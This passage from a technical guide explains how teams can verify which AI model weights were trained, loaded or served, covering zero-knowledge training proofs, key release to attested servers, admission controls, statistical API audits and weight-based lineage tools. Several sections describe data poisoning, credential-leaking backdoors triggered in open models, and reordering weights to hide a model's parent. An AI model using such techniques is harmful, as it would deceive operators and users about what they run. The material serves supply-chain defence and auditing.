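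If the team proved each of 10,000 conversations as a separate step, the whole job would take about 32 days on one GPU. This assumes the shortest of these proving times, 278 seconds per step for a 3-billion-parameter model. The commitments would take up about 1.4 terabytes, at about 136 megabytes per step. Better methods or more GPUs could reduce this, but the overhead is far greater than Atlas's 8%.

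*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports much shorter times, 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per adapter step. Its system combines the proofs of all the steps into one of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can check in under 0.2 seconds. The system also ties the proof to a commitment covering each record's source and license. It can prove, for example, that no more than a set number of medical records were used in each pass through the data.

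These figures should be treated with caution because the description of the experiments doesn't name the base model or its size, though it does give the size of the adapters and the length of the texts. With the default batch of 64 examples, each step would cover 64 times as many examples as one of Liao and colleagues' steps, in about a seventh of their shortest proving time. A much smaller model might explain part of the difference.

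| System | What one proof covers | Model size | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One step of full training | 10.1 million parameters | 882 s |
| ZKAudit | One step of full training | 3.5 million | 328 s |
| zkLoRA | One adapter step on one example | 3 to 13 billion | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | One adapter step | Not stated | 16.8–31.2 s |
| zkLLMPoT | One evaluation of a finished model | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41–131 s, plus commitments |

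Liang and colleagues, whose work is the newest in the table, consider proving the full training of a language model too computationally demanding to be practical. In their method, the trainer instead proves how well the finished weights predict some test texts. The trainer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the texts, so the trainer can't tune the model to the test. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took, and checking the proof takes less than half a second.

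That proof does not cover the model's history, so two models with different origins could both pass. Liang and colleagues warn against treating their certificate as a guarantee of provenance. They also estimated the timings by combining separate measurements of each operation on artificial data.

Zero-knowledge systems also work with whole numbers in a fixed range, whereas ordinary training uses floating-point arithmetic. Akgül and colleagues therefore allow a small error at each step, and their models were 2% to 3% worse on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The team would have to plan for this before training, so it could not produce a proof for an ordinary SageMaker job it ran last year.

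For now, a trusted execution environment is a more realistic way than a proof to attest the whole fine-tuning job. Akgül and colleagues suggest combining the two, using the hardware to attest the software that selects the data and the proof to verify the arithmetic. In their tests, the hardware part added 3% to 6% to the running time.

### Poisoned data and missing ancestors

If the team trains on a poisoned dataset with approved software, Atlas still produces a valid attestation, and a zero-knowledge proof of the same job would also be valid. Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise language models of every size tested. One of the draft's examples uses a collection of 15 million documents, where 250 would be one in 60,000. The signed root would commit the producer to the whole collection without showing which documents were harmful.

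The chain helps the team find the affected models once somebody discovers the poisoning. It does not detect the poisoning itself, and *Attesting LLM Pipelines* acknowledges that scanning a model's files cannot reliably reveal a backdoor.

Labels in the records have the same limitation. Akgül and colleagues can prove that a training job stayed within its quota for medical records, but the proof counts only records labelled as medical. Similarly, a record with a false license would pass a check that allows only licensed data.

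The team's chain would start with the raw conversations and the base model a93c from Hugging Face. If the base model's publisher never attested its training, the team can't add that history later. An OpenSSF signature, which Spoczynski and colleagues suggest Atlas could incorporate, would at least identify who released the file. Without one, every attestation in the chain could be valid even if a stranger had uploaded the base model's weights under a hijacked name.

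## Checking which weights a server has loaded: Weight Custody Manifests

A server may be using different weights from those its team's model registry lists as deployed, even if the team's signatures and training records are all in order. Suppose the registry lists version 12. If nobody has restarted the server since version 11, the old weights are still in its memory. If it restarted while S3 was unreachable, it may have loaded an older file from its local cache. An engineer may also have deployed a quantized copy to fit a smaller GPU, or attached an adapter. Checking the version 12 file in S3 would not detect any of these differences, because that file still has the right digest.

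The team operates the server, so it can make its cluster refuse unapproved models. Weight Custody Manifests (WCM) are mainly for companies that license their weights to somebody else and so don't control the machines. Customers see only the model's answers, so they have to rely on statistical tests unless the operator gives them more information.

### A decryption key for approved software only

A Weight Custody Manifest states the conditions under which a server may decrypt a model. OPAQUE, which runs AI workloads in trusted execution environments, published the format. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explained it in September 2026 in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

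Suppose a bank licenses the team's fine-tuned model but insists on running it on its own servers, because the model will read confidential records. The team sends the weights in encrypted form, and the bank's server has to obtain the key:

1. The team writes a manifest that identifies the weights, lists the measurements of the serving software it approves, and specifies the hardware evidence it requires. The team and a custodian, which runs a key-release service called the key broker, both sign the manifest.
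2. The bank starts the serving software in a trusted execution environment. The software asks the broker for a challenge, a fresh value that works only once.
3. The processor signs a report that covers the challenge, the software's measurement and a temporary public key for this launch. If the manifest requires a GPU, the GPU supplies evidence too.
4. The broker checks the report's signatures and certificates, whether any of them have been revoked, and whether the measurement is on the approved list.
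5. If everything passes, the broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it to the server.

Because of the challenge, the bank can't reuse an old report from a machine it has since changed. If someone passes on a genuine report from another server, the temporary key ensures that only that other server can read the broker's reply.

Siddique ran a public example with two requests that differed only in the measurement of the serving software. The broker released a key for the approved measurement and refused the other, giving the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements". It would refuse a useful change as well as a malicious one. If the bank installed a security update that changed the measurement, its server would not get a key until the team approved the new version.

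As with any signature, the broker must know in advance whose manifest to trust, or the bank could write and sign its own.

This arrangement would prevent some of the mismatches described above. The bank's engineers could not quantize the weights on a laptop, because they would never have a readable copy. This protection depends on the approved software, however, and Siddique warns that any function it has for exporting the weights will still work inside the protected environment. Similarly, if the software accepts adapters, someone could load one after launch without changing the launch measurement. The bank could also run a different model on an ordinary server and send its users there. The broker's records would show that it had released the key, but not which server answered a particular question.

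Permission to use the key expires unless the server renews it at preset intervals. If the server fails to renew it, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key. This lets the team withdraw access when a license ends, but a long outage at the broker could also take the bank's model offline. Siddique notes that the operator has to connect the expiry rule to the serving software and a suitable clock, and that a status change in a Python program does not prove that the key is gone from memory.

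### How far OPAQUE has tested WCM

Weight Custody Manifests is a pre-1.0 specification with a software kit and a public suite of 91 tests. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the tests use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The public demonstration runs the broker and the server in one ordinary Python process, with a placeholder key. Passing the tests shows that the code follows its own rules, but not that a particular machine protects the weights.

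OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It reports that two independent builds of its kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Because both builds used the same kit, the match is not evidence that another organisation could implement the specification and get compatible results. No independent implementation seems to exist yet.

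Like Atlas, WCM is vulnerable to physical attacks on the hardware, as OPAQUE acknowledges. An attacker who extracts a processor's signing key can sign false reports that the broker can't tell from genuine ones.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* uses the same underlying idea as OPAQUE. The model provider encrypts the model, builds and signs the software image that may run it, and puts the keys and release policy into a key management service on the customer's premises. WCM puts the release conditions in a signed manifest that travels with the model's identity, which should make them easier for several companies to inspect and use. WCM can also link the manifest to an OpenSSF signature on the same weights.

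### Refusing a model at admission

A team that runs its own servers and doesn't need to hide the weights from itself can use a simpler control, checking the model before the server starts. Many companies run their servers on Kubernetes, an open-source system that manages containers across a cluster of machines. Kubernetes starts containers in groups called pods, and an admission controller can refuse a request to create a pod. An admission controller is one way to build the promotion gate that Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*.

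Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, describes a working example that uses Kyverno, a policy tool for Kubernetes. He packages each model as a container image. The cluster mounts the model only if it passes these checks:

- The image comes from the cluster's own registry, and the pod requests it by digest.
- The image has a signature made with the operator's key.
- The model has an AI bill of materials signed with the same key.
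- The bill of materials declares an Apache 2.0 or MIT license.

In one test, the cluster refused a model with a valid signature because its bill of materials listed its license as GPL version 3, which the site doesn't allow. An ordinary policy that checks only the registry and signature would have let the model run. But the license check can't detect a false entry in the bill of materials. Mikhalev tests the rules every day with seven pods, one that the cluster should admit and six that it should refuse. He also checks that each refusal comes from the right rule, since a pod that failed because of a typo would otherwise look like a correct refusal.

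Sigstore's developers built a related tool for models with OpenSSF signatures, a Kubernetes operator (a program that automates tasks in a cluster) that verifies models before use. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* explains that the existing command-line tools were not designed for clusters. The operator looks for particular labels and settings and presumably does not check pods that lack the label, so a team that adopts it should also block those pods.

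### What can change after the check

Kubernetes (2023) describes a process for container images in which the controller evaluates the policy, then the cluster pulls the image if it needs to. If a pod requests a model by a tag such as "latest", someone could move the tag between the two steps. This is the same kind of flaw that Zaban and Shani found in Diffusers. Mikhalev's rule that pods must request models by digest prevents it.

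A longer gap in checking begins once the pod is running. An admission controller acts on requests to the cluster, such as a request to create a pod, but does not monitor which files a program opens later. When a container crashes, Kubernetes normally restarts it in the same pod without a new admission check.

| Event | Does the admission check run again? | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| The team creates a new pod | Yes | Require a digest and a signature |
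| The container restarts and rereads the weights from a writable folder | No | Mount the weights read-only |
| The server downloads a model by name | No | Block the download or check the digest at every load |
| An engineer adds an adapter to the running server | No | Disable this feature or verify each adapter |

Adapters are easy to overlook because they can change a model's answers without changing its base weights. Some serving programs, including vLLM, can load an adapter while running. If the team then hashed the base model again, it would still get the digest it expected. Its record of a deployment should therefore list every adapter along with the digest of the base model.

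The most direct check is to compute the digest from the weights in memory, as Gan and Ghodsi do on the GPU, and repeat it after each reload. The check catches mistakes better than fraud because it depends on the server being secure.

### Comparing answers with a reference model

A customer who has only API access can't hash the weights, but can send prompts to the API and compare the answers with those of a model whose weights are known. One answer is rarely enough, because language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so identical weights can give different answers to the same prompt.

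Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare two collections of answers. The customer sends the API a set of prompts, several times each, then runs the published weights on the same prompts. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token (or the same character, if the API returns only text). It then calculates a distance:

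Distance = average matches within the reference answers + average matches within the API's answers − 2 × average matches between the two collections

Suppose the answers are 50 tokens long, and two answers from the reference model match at 12 positions on average, as do two answers from the API. If an answer from the reference model and one from the API also match at 12 positions on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If they match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6.

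A small distance can arise by chance. To judge whether 6 is large, the customer can pool all the answers, split them randomly into two collections many times, and calculate the distance for each split. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a distance of 6 or more, the customer can reject the claim that the two models behave identically.

Gao and colleagues tried this on quantized and watermarked versions of five Llama and Mistral models. With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, or 250 answers from the API, the tests had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. They were much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. The same method detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

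In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints from nine companies that offered Llama models, at a cost of no more than a dollar per audit. They accepted either full-precision or 16-bit weights as genuine and still found that 11 endpoints gave different answers from Meta's published models.

These 11 failures do not prove that the companies had loaded the wrong weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, but their answers seemed less varied than the reference model's. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, would have this effect even with the right weights. The researchers requested a temperature of 1 but couldn't see whether each company applied it.

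### More recent tests

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that needs only one API answer per prompt. The customer generates many answers to the same prompt with the reference model and ranks the API's answer among them by a score. If the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If the API's answers often rank near one end, the API differs from the reference model in some way.

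They compared three methods on 4-bit and 8-bit copies of three small models. None reliably detected the 8-bit copies of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Gao and colleagues had detected 8-bit copies, including one of an earlier Mistral 7B model, but with different prompts and settings. A customer can't assume that the statistical power reported for one experiment will carry over to another model.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) applied Model Equality Testing to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known commercial models. Because the weights of these models are secret, the researchers took their reference answers from the official APIs. One service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official models on both mathematics and science questions. The researchers caution that passing the test would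 not have proved the service honest, because the test covers only the answers it samples.

A dishonest provider could make detection harder by sending only some requests, such as one in ten, to a cheaper model, so that most of the answers a customer collects are genuine. A test also has to allow for differences between honest providers in temperature, hidden system prompts and repetition penalties, while still detecting the substitute.

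Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate the two. Their test runs the claimed model on each answer from the API and calculates how surprising every token is, meaning how low a probability the model gave it. It then scores the whole answer:

Score = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

If an answer's total surprise is 62, the model's expected total is 45 and the standard deviation is 5, the score is 3.4. The test then finds the single temperature that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero. A provider's settings usually shift every answer's score, so this adjustment removes much of their effect. Answers from a different model tend to remain unusual at any temperature, so the test counts the answers that still score above 3.

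Mei and colleagues generated answers from the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, then set the threshold high enough to pass the configuration with the largest number of unusual answers. In one experiment the threshold was 7 unusual answers out of 200. If a provider used a substitute model for a tenth of the requests, about 20 of the 200 answers would come from the substitute, and the test would detect it if at least eight answers were unusual.

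The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the choice of configurations. Without the configurations that had repetition penalties, the test wrongly flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits. With the full set, the highest false-alarm rate on any of 26 apparently honest endpoints was 6.9%. At that rate, a customer who ran an audit every week would still get three or four false alarms a year, so it would be wise to repeat a failed audit before accusing anyone.

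The table shows the chance of detecting, from 200 answers, a provider that replaces 10% of requests. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400. The long answers also used each provider's default settings.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, served by another company | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, served by its developer | 42% | 0% |
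| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper relative | 89% | 100% |

Doubling the number of answers to 400 raised the figures in the first row to 62% and 93%. It didn't help with long answers from the previous release on its developer's platform, which the test almost never caught, even when a quarter of the requests went to that release. The team's out-of-date cache would cause this kind of substitution, so a passed audit is weak evidence against that fault.

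Mei and colleagues also adapted the two earlier tests to the same legitimate configurations. Neither detected 10% substitution on short answers with 200 requests. This comparison comes from a company preprint by the makers of the competing test, so an outside group should repeat it. It is plausible, though, that a test designed to detect any difference loses power when it must allow for so many legitimate ones.

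API-TAIL is not much use for finding quantized copies. It accepts some configurations with 8-bit or 4-bit weights as legitimate. In audits with short answers, it flagged endpoints using FP4, a 4-bit format, at most 1.3% of the time. With long answers, the rate ranged from zero for the Qwen endpoints to 53% for one Gemma endpoint, which also added its own system prompt and ignored the requested temperature.

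An API-TAIL audit of 200 answers cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. The customer also needs a copy of the claimed model, so customers cannot use it to check models whose weights are secret.

### What customers still need from the operator

The team's own customers would have this problem, because its fine-tuned weights are private. They could save some of the model's answers and use Model Equality Testing to compare them with later ones. A difference would suggest that something had changed, but wouldn't show whether the team had deployed version 12 as announced or an engineer had attached the wrong adapter. If the server had used the wrong weights from the start, the comparison would not reveal the error.

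A model that matches well can still contain a backdoor. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a public dataset and a rented GPU, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). The altered model leaked a project's credentials when it encountered a trigger. A statistical test might detect side effects of the extra training but would be unlikely to include the trigger. In a separate experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters, which might leave even fewer side effects. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise companies to establish a model's provenance before testing its behaviour, and to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

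An operator could give customers better evidence of which weights it has loaded than the model's answers alone. Sharif's draft proposes that the server sign each answer with a key tied to a particular deployed model. In August, OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE, a format for hardware-backed records of which software ran and which policies it enforced. With either, a customer would still have to check that the signed record names the expected weights and any adapters, since a validly signed record that lists only "version 12" would just repeat what is already in the registry.

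## Inferring a model's ancestry from its weights: Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

An engineer might quantize a model on a laptop, then leave the company without recording which model it was. The team would still have the file in S3, but SageMaker's graph would show no parent for it. The team may still be able to infer the model's ancestry from its weights, because fine-tuning and quantizing leave most of a model's numerical patterns in place. In April 2026 Cisco, a networking and security company, released Model Provenance Kit, an open-source tool that looks for these patterns.

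### What publishers declare on Hugging Face

A publisher on Hugging Face can name a model's parent in a metadata field called `base_model`. The field is optional and nobody verifies it, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). The paper cites a count by other researchers in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent. Some of these models presumably have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch.

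Other documentation is also patchy. Stalnaker's *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* covers 760,460 models, using data collected in July 2024, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers about 2 million. The table combines their counts with those from *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*.

| What the publisher provides | Share of models | Source |
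|---|---|---|
| A model card | 67.0% | *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* |
| A license in the metadata | 37.8% | Stalnaker |
| A parent in the metadata | 29.6% | *Permissive-Washing* |
| A training dataset in the metadata | 7.1% | *Permissive-Washing* |
| A file with the license text | 6.6% of a sample of 6,664 | *Permissive-Washing* |

Even when a publisher declares a model's parent, the parent may be hard to identify. Stalnaker could not match 2,501 declarations to any model on the hub, and found 675 models that listed themselves as their own parent. In 16,477 cases the publisher named the parent but not its owner. One such name, roberta-base, belonged to 40 models. Hugging Face gives every model a unique internal ID, which would avoid the ambiguity, but Stalnaker found no publisher who used it to identify a parent.

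The text of a model card sometimes names the parent when the metadata doesn't. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 derived models whose metadata fields the benchmark had removed. A simple program that listed every model named in the card found the correct parent 54.3% of the time. All of these models had known parents, so the program would probably do worse on models with poorer documentation.

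Researchers who fill in missing metadata may also simplify it. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) has 35,101 parent-child pairs in its incomplete dataset and 141,669 in its completed one. It keeps only one parent per model so that merged models don't distort its statistics. That makes sense for counting, but someone using the data for a recall would miss a merged model's other parents.

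### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Its launch post attributed the model's gains to "our first continued pretraining run" but did not name the base model, according to *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*. A developer called Fynn then found that a response from Cursor's API contained an identifier for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

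Cursor confirmed the connection after users pressed it for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that Moonshot said Cursor had authorisation through a commercial partnership that Fireworks AI facilitated. It also reports that Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the launch post had omitted Kimi and said future announcements would address provenance more clearly. Composer 2.5, a later version, also builds on Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

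Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Continued pretraining starts from the parent's weights, so every weight in Composer 2 could descend from one in Kimi K2.5, even if the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing.

Cisco cites Composer 2 to show why companies need clear provenance, but Cursor's customers could not have used Cisco's kit to discover the connection. The kit needs downloadable weights, and customers had only the model's answers. Tests through an API can detect related models, but *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that several relatives may look equally likely to be the source.

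### How the kit compares two models

The kit first screens the two models' architectures by reading their configuration files, which describe features such as the number and size of the layers. If the architectures match exactly, or belong to the same family and have matching dimensions, the kit reports a "Confirmed Match". The final score then comes from the architecture alone, according to the kit's documentation, Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*.

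This shortcut could produce false matches, because two companies can train the same published design from scratch. Cisco acknowledges that a configuration file can't show whether somebody copied the weights, so a user who gets a "Confirmed Match" should also look at the score from the weights.

If the architecture screen finds no match, the kit compares five signals from the weights. Two use embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent tokens. Another uses the normalization layers, which keep the model's internal values in a suitable range. Several comparisons use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

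| Signal | What the kit measures in each model | How it compares the two models |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How similar the embeddings of selected tokens are to one another | Correlation between the two sets of similarities |
| Embedding norm distribution | The length of each token's embedding | Cosine similarity of the two histograms |
| Norm layer fingerprint | The weights in the normalization layers | Cosine similarity |
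| Layer energy profile | The overall size of the weights in each layer | Correlation across the layers |
| Weight-value cosine | Weight values in a sample of layers | Average cosine similarity |

To compare anchor similarity, the kit might calculate how close "dog" is to "cat" and to "car" in one model, then check whether the other model has the same pattern. Rotating all of a model's embeddings together would change every number in them but leave this pattern intact. Cisco's announcement describes the last signal as a direct comparison of weight values, while the documentation describes it as a comparison of statistical summaries of each layer.

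The kit then takes a weighted average of the signals. With s for each signal's similarity and w for its weight in the average:

Identity score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₅s₅) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₅)

The kit gives more weight to signals that separated related from unrelated pairs more clearly in Cisco's tests. If it can't compute a signal, for example because the models have different numbers of layers, it leaves that signal out of both sums. The remaining signals then determine the whole score, even if there are only one or two. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool handles this more cautiously, replacing a missing signal with its average value for unrelated models.

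Cisco calls a score above 0.75 a high-confidence match and a score between 0.65 and 0.75 a weak one. The kit also compares tokenizers but leaves them out of the score, because developers often reuse them. For example, StableLM and Pythia share a tokenizer, although neither was derived from the other's weights.

The team can compare two models or scan one against Cisco's database of about 150 base models. If the true parent isn't in the database, the scan may return only a related model or no match.

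### The 111-pair benchmark

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, counting scores above 0.70 as matches. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports 96.4% accuracy, 98.1% precision (the share of reported matches that were correct) and 94.6% recall (the share of related pairs the kit found). These figures imply the kit missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair.

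Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes to a model's architecture, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers or completely rebuilding its vocabulary. Such changes would explain why the kit missed a related pair, but not why it produced a false positive. Cisco's announcement doesn't identify the pair that was wrongly matched.

The accuracy figure is probably too high. According to the kit's documentation, Cisco set the weights of the five signals using a 111-pair benchmark, apparently the same one on which it measured accuracy. It would be fairer to test the kit on models that Cisco didn't use to design the score.

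Even a low rate of false matches also matters more in a scan, because a scan makes many comparisons. If the kit wrongly matched one in 56 unrelated models, comparing a model with all 150 in the database would produce two or three false matches. The real number is likely to be lower, because Cisco chose many of the unrelated pairs to be difficult and a scan skips models of very different sizes.

Bin Adil and Aamir report that their own tool made no false matches in 107 comparisons and identified the correct parent for all 13 derived models. They took the true parents from the publishers' technical reports and release notes because `base_model` was the field they wanted to check. But a tool that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated models would still have about a one-in-three chance of making no false matches in 107 comparisons.

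### Why fine-tuning leaves the signals largely intact

A developer who trains a model from scratch normally starts with random weights. Two long lists of independent random numbers are almost perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is close to 0, and training the two models separately does little to bring them together. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly. Suppose the total change is a tenth as large as the original weights and perpendicular to them. The cosine similarity between parent and child is then:

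1 / √(1 + 0.1²) = 0.995

Quantizing also makes only small changes. Bin Adil and Aamir measured a similarity of 0.998 between Mistral-7B-v0.1 and a 4-bit copy of it. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

Their tool gets such results without reading the whole model. It downloads samples from the same positions in every model, about 100 to 300 megabytes in total, instead of the full 15 gigabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model. The team could use it to check a model's declared parent in about two minutes, before deciding whether to download the model.

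### Distillation, pruning and heavy retraining

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another model, the teacher. If the student starts from random weights, its weights carry no direct trace of the teacher's. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore consider distillation undetectable by any method that compares weights.

Cisco has published a standard, the Model Provenance Constitution, that specifies when one model counts as a descendant of another. The standard counts distillation as a form of descent, along with fine-tuning, merging and quantization, so a student model can be a descendant under Cisco's rules and still get a low score from its kit.

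Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero to make it smaller. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how pruning affects a method for identifying which of two related models is the parent. On GPT-2, the method remained stable when they pruned up to half of the child's weights, but became less reliable when they severely pruned all of the base model's descendants.

Comparing weights directly becomes less reliable after long further training, so investigators look for broader patterns. In July 2025, an anonymous group compared how widely the attention weights vary from layer to layer in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The correlation was 0.927, whereas unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. Huawei denied that Pangu descended from Qwen, and the group's repository later disappeared. The high correlation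 justified further investigation, but it was weak evidence for a public accusation because it was a single signal.

### Recovering the ingredients of a merge

A merged model has several parents, so a tool that looks for the single closest match can miss the others. Bin Adil and Aamir instead try to estimate how much each parent contributed. Most merging methods approximately average the parents' weights, and the same average applies to any sample of those weights.

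Suppose each model has only two weights. The base model is (10, 10), and two developers fine-tune it to (11, 10) and (10, 12). Averaging the fine-tuned models equally gives (10.5, 11). Subtracting the base from each model leaves only the changes:

(0.5, 1) = 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 2)

The two factors of 0.5 are the merging proportions. Subtracting the base matters because the original models are nearly identical, so their contributions are hard to tell apart, but their changes from the base usually point in different directions.

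The method estimated the proportions of one real merge to within 0.011 of the published values. For another merge, whose proportions varied by layer, the estimates had a correlation of 0.999 with the published ones. To get such estimates, the investigator has to include the right parents among the candidates.

An ordinary fine-tuned model can also look slightly like a merge, because adding a second candidate nearly always improves the fit. In Bin Adil and Aamir's tests, the second candidate reduced the remaining error by about 25% for models that were not merges, and by about 40% for merges that someone had then fine-tuned. Their tool reports a merge only when the reduction exceeds 30%, so it may miss a merge that someone has trained much further.

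### Deliberate disguise

Someone who wants to hide a model's parent can reorder its internal units and adjust the connections to match. The model still gives the same answers, but its weights are in different positions, so a direct comparison with the parent finds little similarity. Reordering the rows and columns of a weight matrix doesn't change some other measurements, such as its singular values. These describe how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions.

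A model with matching singular values but very different weights would therefore be suspicious. A determined attacker could try to alter both, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that defeated fingerprints that researchers had thought were robust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly states that these methods can be circumvented but are still informative in many cases.

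Cisco's standard discusses deliberate concealment, such as rewriting a model's metadata or replacing its tokenizer. Comparing only the weights is a good defense against both. But the difficult cases Cisco lists in its benchmark don't include weights rearranged to avoid detection, so the benchmark's accuracy figure doesn't show how well the kit would handle them.

### Working out which model came first

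Comparing model A with model B gives the same similarity as comparing B with A, so the score can't show which is the parent. Li and colleagues solve this by adding a third model, called a witness, from the same family.

Suppose a base model is at the point (0, 0) on a graph, and two fine-tuned models are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The fine-tuned models lie in perpendicular directions from the base, so the cosine similarity between those directions is 0. From (1, 0), the base and the other fine-tuned model both lie roughly to the left, and the cosine similarity is 0.71. To decide which of two models is the parent, the method calculates the similarity from each and chooses the model with the lower value.

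This works if separate fine-tuning runs change the weights in sufficiently different directions. The method chooses correctly when:

cosine similarity of the two changes < (size of the child's change / size of the witness's change) / 2

If the child has changed a tenth as much as the witness, the method works only if the similarity of their changes is below 0.05. It is therefore most likely to fail when the child was lightly fine-tuned, or when the child and witness had similar training.

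The researchers tested 176 language models in 16 families. With one witness, the method identified the parent in 95.3% of decisions. Two earlier methods, which score each model separately, were correct in 76.9% and 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. A variant of the new method also found the base model in all 16 families.

The reference answers came from Hugging Face's metadata and model descriptions, so they may contain errors. The method also requires knowing that the models belong to the same family. It was less successful at distinguishing parent-child pairs from sibling pairs, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%.

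Reconstructing a full family tree requires all of these decisions. Most of the tests covered models derived directly from a base. Li and colleagues also trained five chains of three successive models and ordered each one correctly, but they didn't test complex family trees. When they merged two fine-tuned models, the method usually placed the result below their shared base without identifying the two parents.

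### What a match is evidence of

To establish that one model descends from another, Cisco's standard requires the publisher's documentation, verification of the actual checkpoints (for example, by matching hashes), or an authoritative outside analysis. Cisco does not accept statistical similarity as proof. If the evidence is ambiguous, it treats the models as independent, because a false match could lead to an unfounded licensing claim. The kit's label "Confirmed Match" therefore sounds more certain than Cisco's own standard allows.

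*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests the kit on NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built from Alibaba's Qwen models. For each Nemotron model, the researchers used only the identity score to find the 15 most similar models in a catalog of 184.

| Documented origin of the Nemotron model | Models tested | Average share of Qwen models among the closest 15 |
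|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22 | 20.9% |
| NVIDIA's own base models | 9 | 11.9% |
| Meta's Llama | 6 | 0.0% |

Qwen models made up 12.0% of the catalog, so the pattern fits the documented origins. But the pattern is an average over groups, so it doesn't show that the kit would identify the parent of any one model.

Chang and colleagues also used a method from the company VAIL that compares how models respond to fixed inputs. In this comparison, the models built on NVIDIA's own weights resembled Qwen more often than chance would predict. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which might explain the resemblance, but the researchers could not rule out other causes. A model can therefore resemble another because of its training data, without inheriting any weights.

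A match also doesn't show any models that came between the two. NVIDIA made AceReason-Nemotron-7B from a DeepSeek model that was descended from Qwen. A scan that matched it to Qwen would identify the right family but would not reveal the DeepSeek model or any fault DeepSeek had introduced.

A match also can't always identify the exact version. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports a tie when a fine-tuned model fits both Mistral-7B-v0.1 and v0.3. Tampering is even harder to detect, because an attacker who uploaded a backdoored model under an abandoned name might have changed only 0.02% of its weights, and a fingerprint would match it to the genuine model.

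The team can use the kit to narrow down the likely parents of the file from the laptop, including its own fine-tuned models if it adds them to a private database. It can then confirm the exact parent by repeating the quantization on those candidates, and continue the trace from any records it kept of that model.

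## AI bills of materials and the EU AI Act

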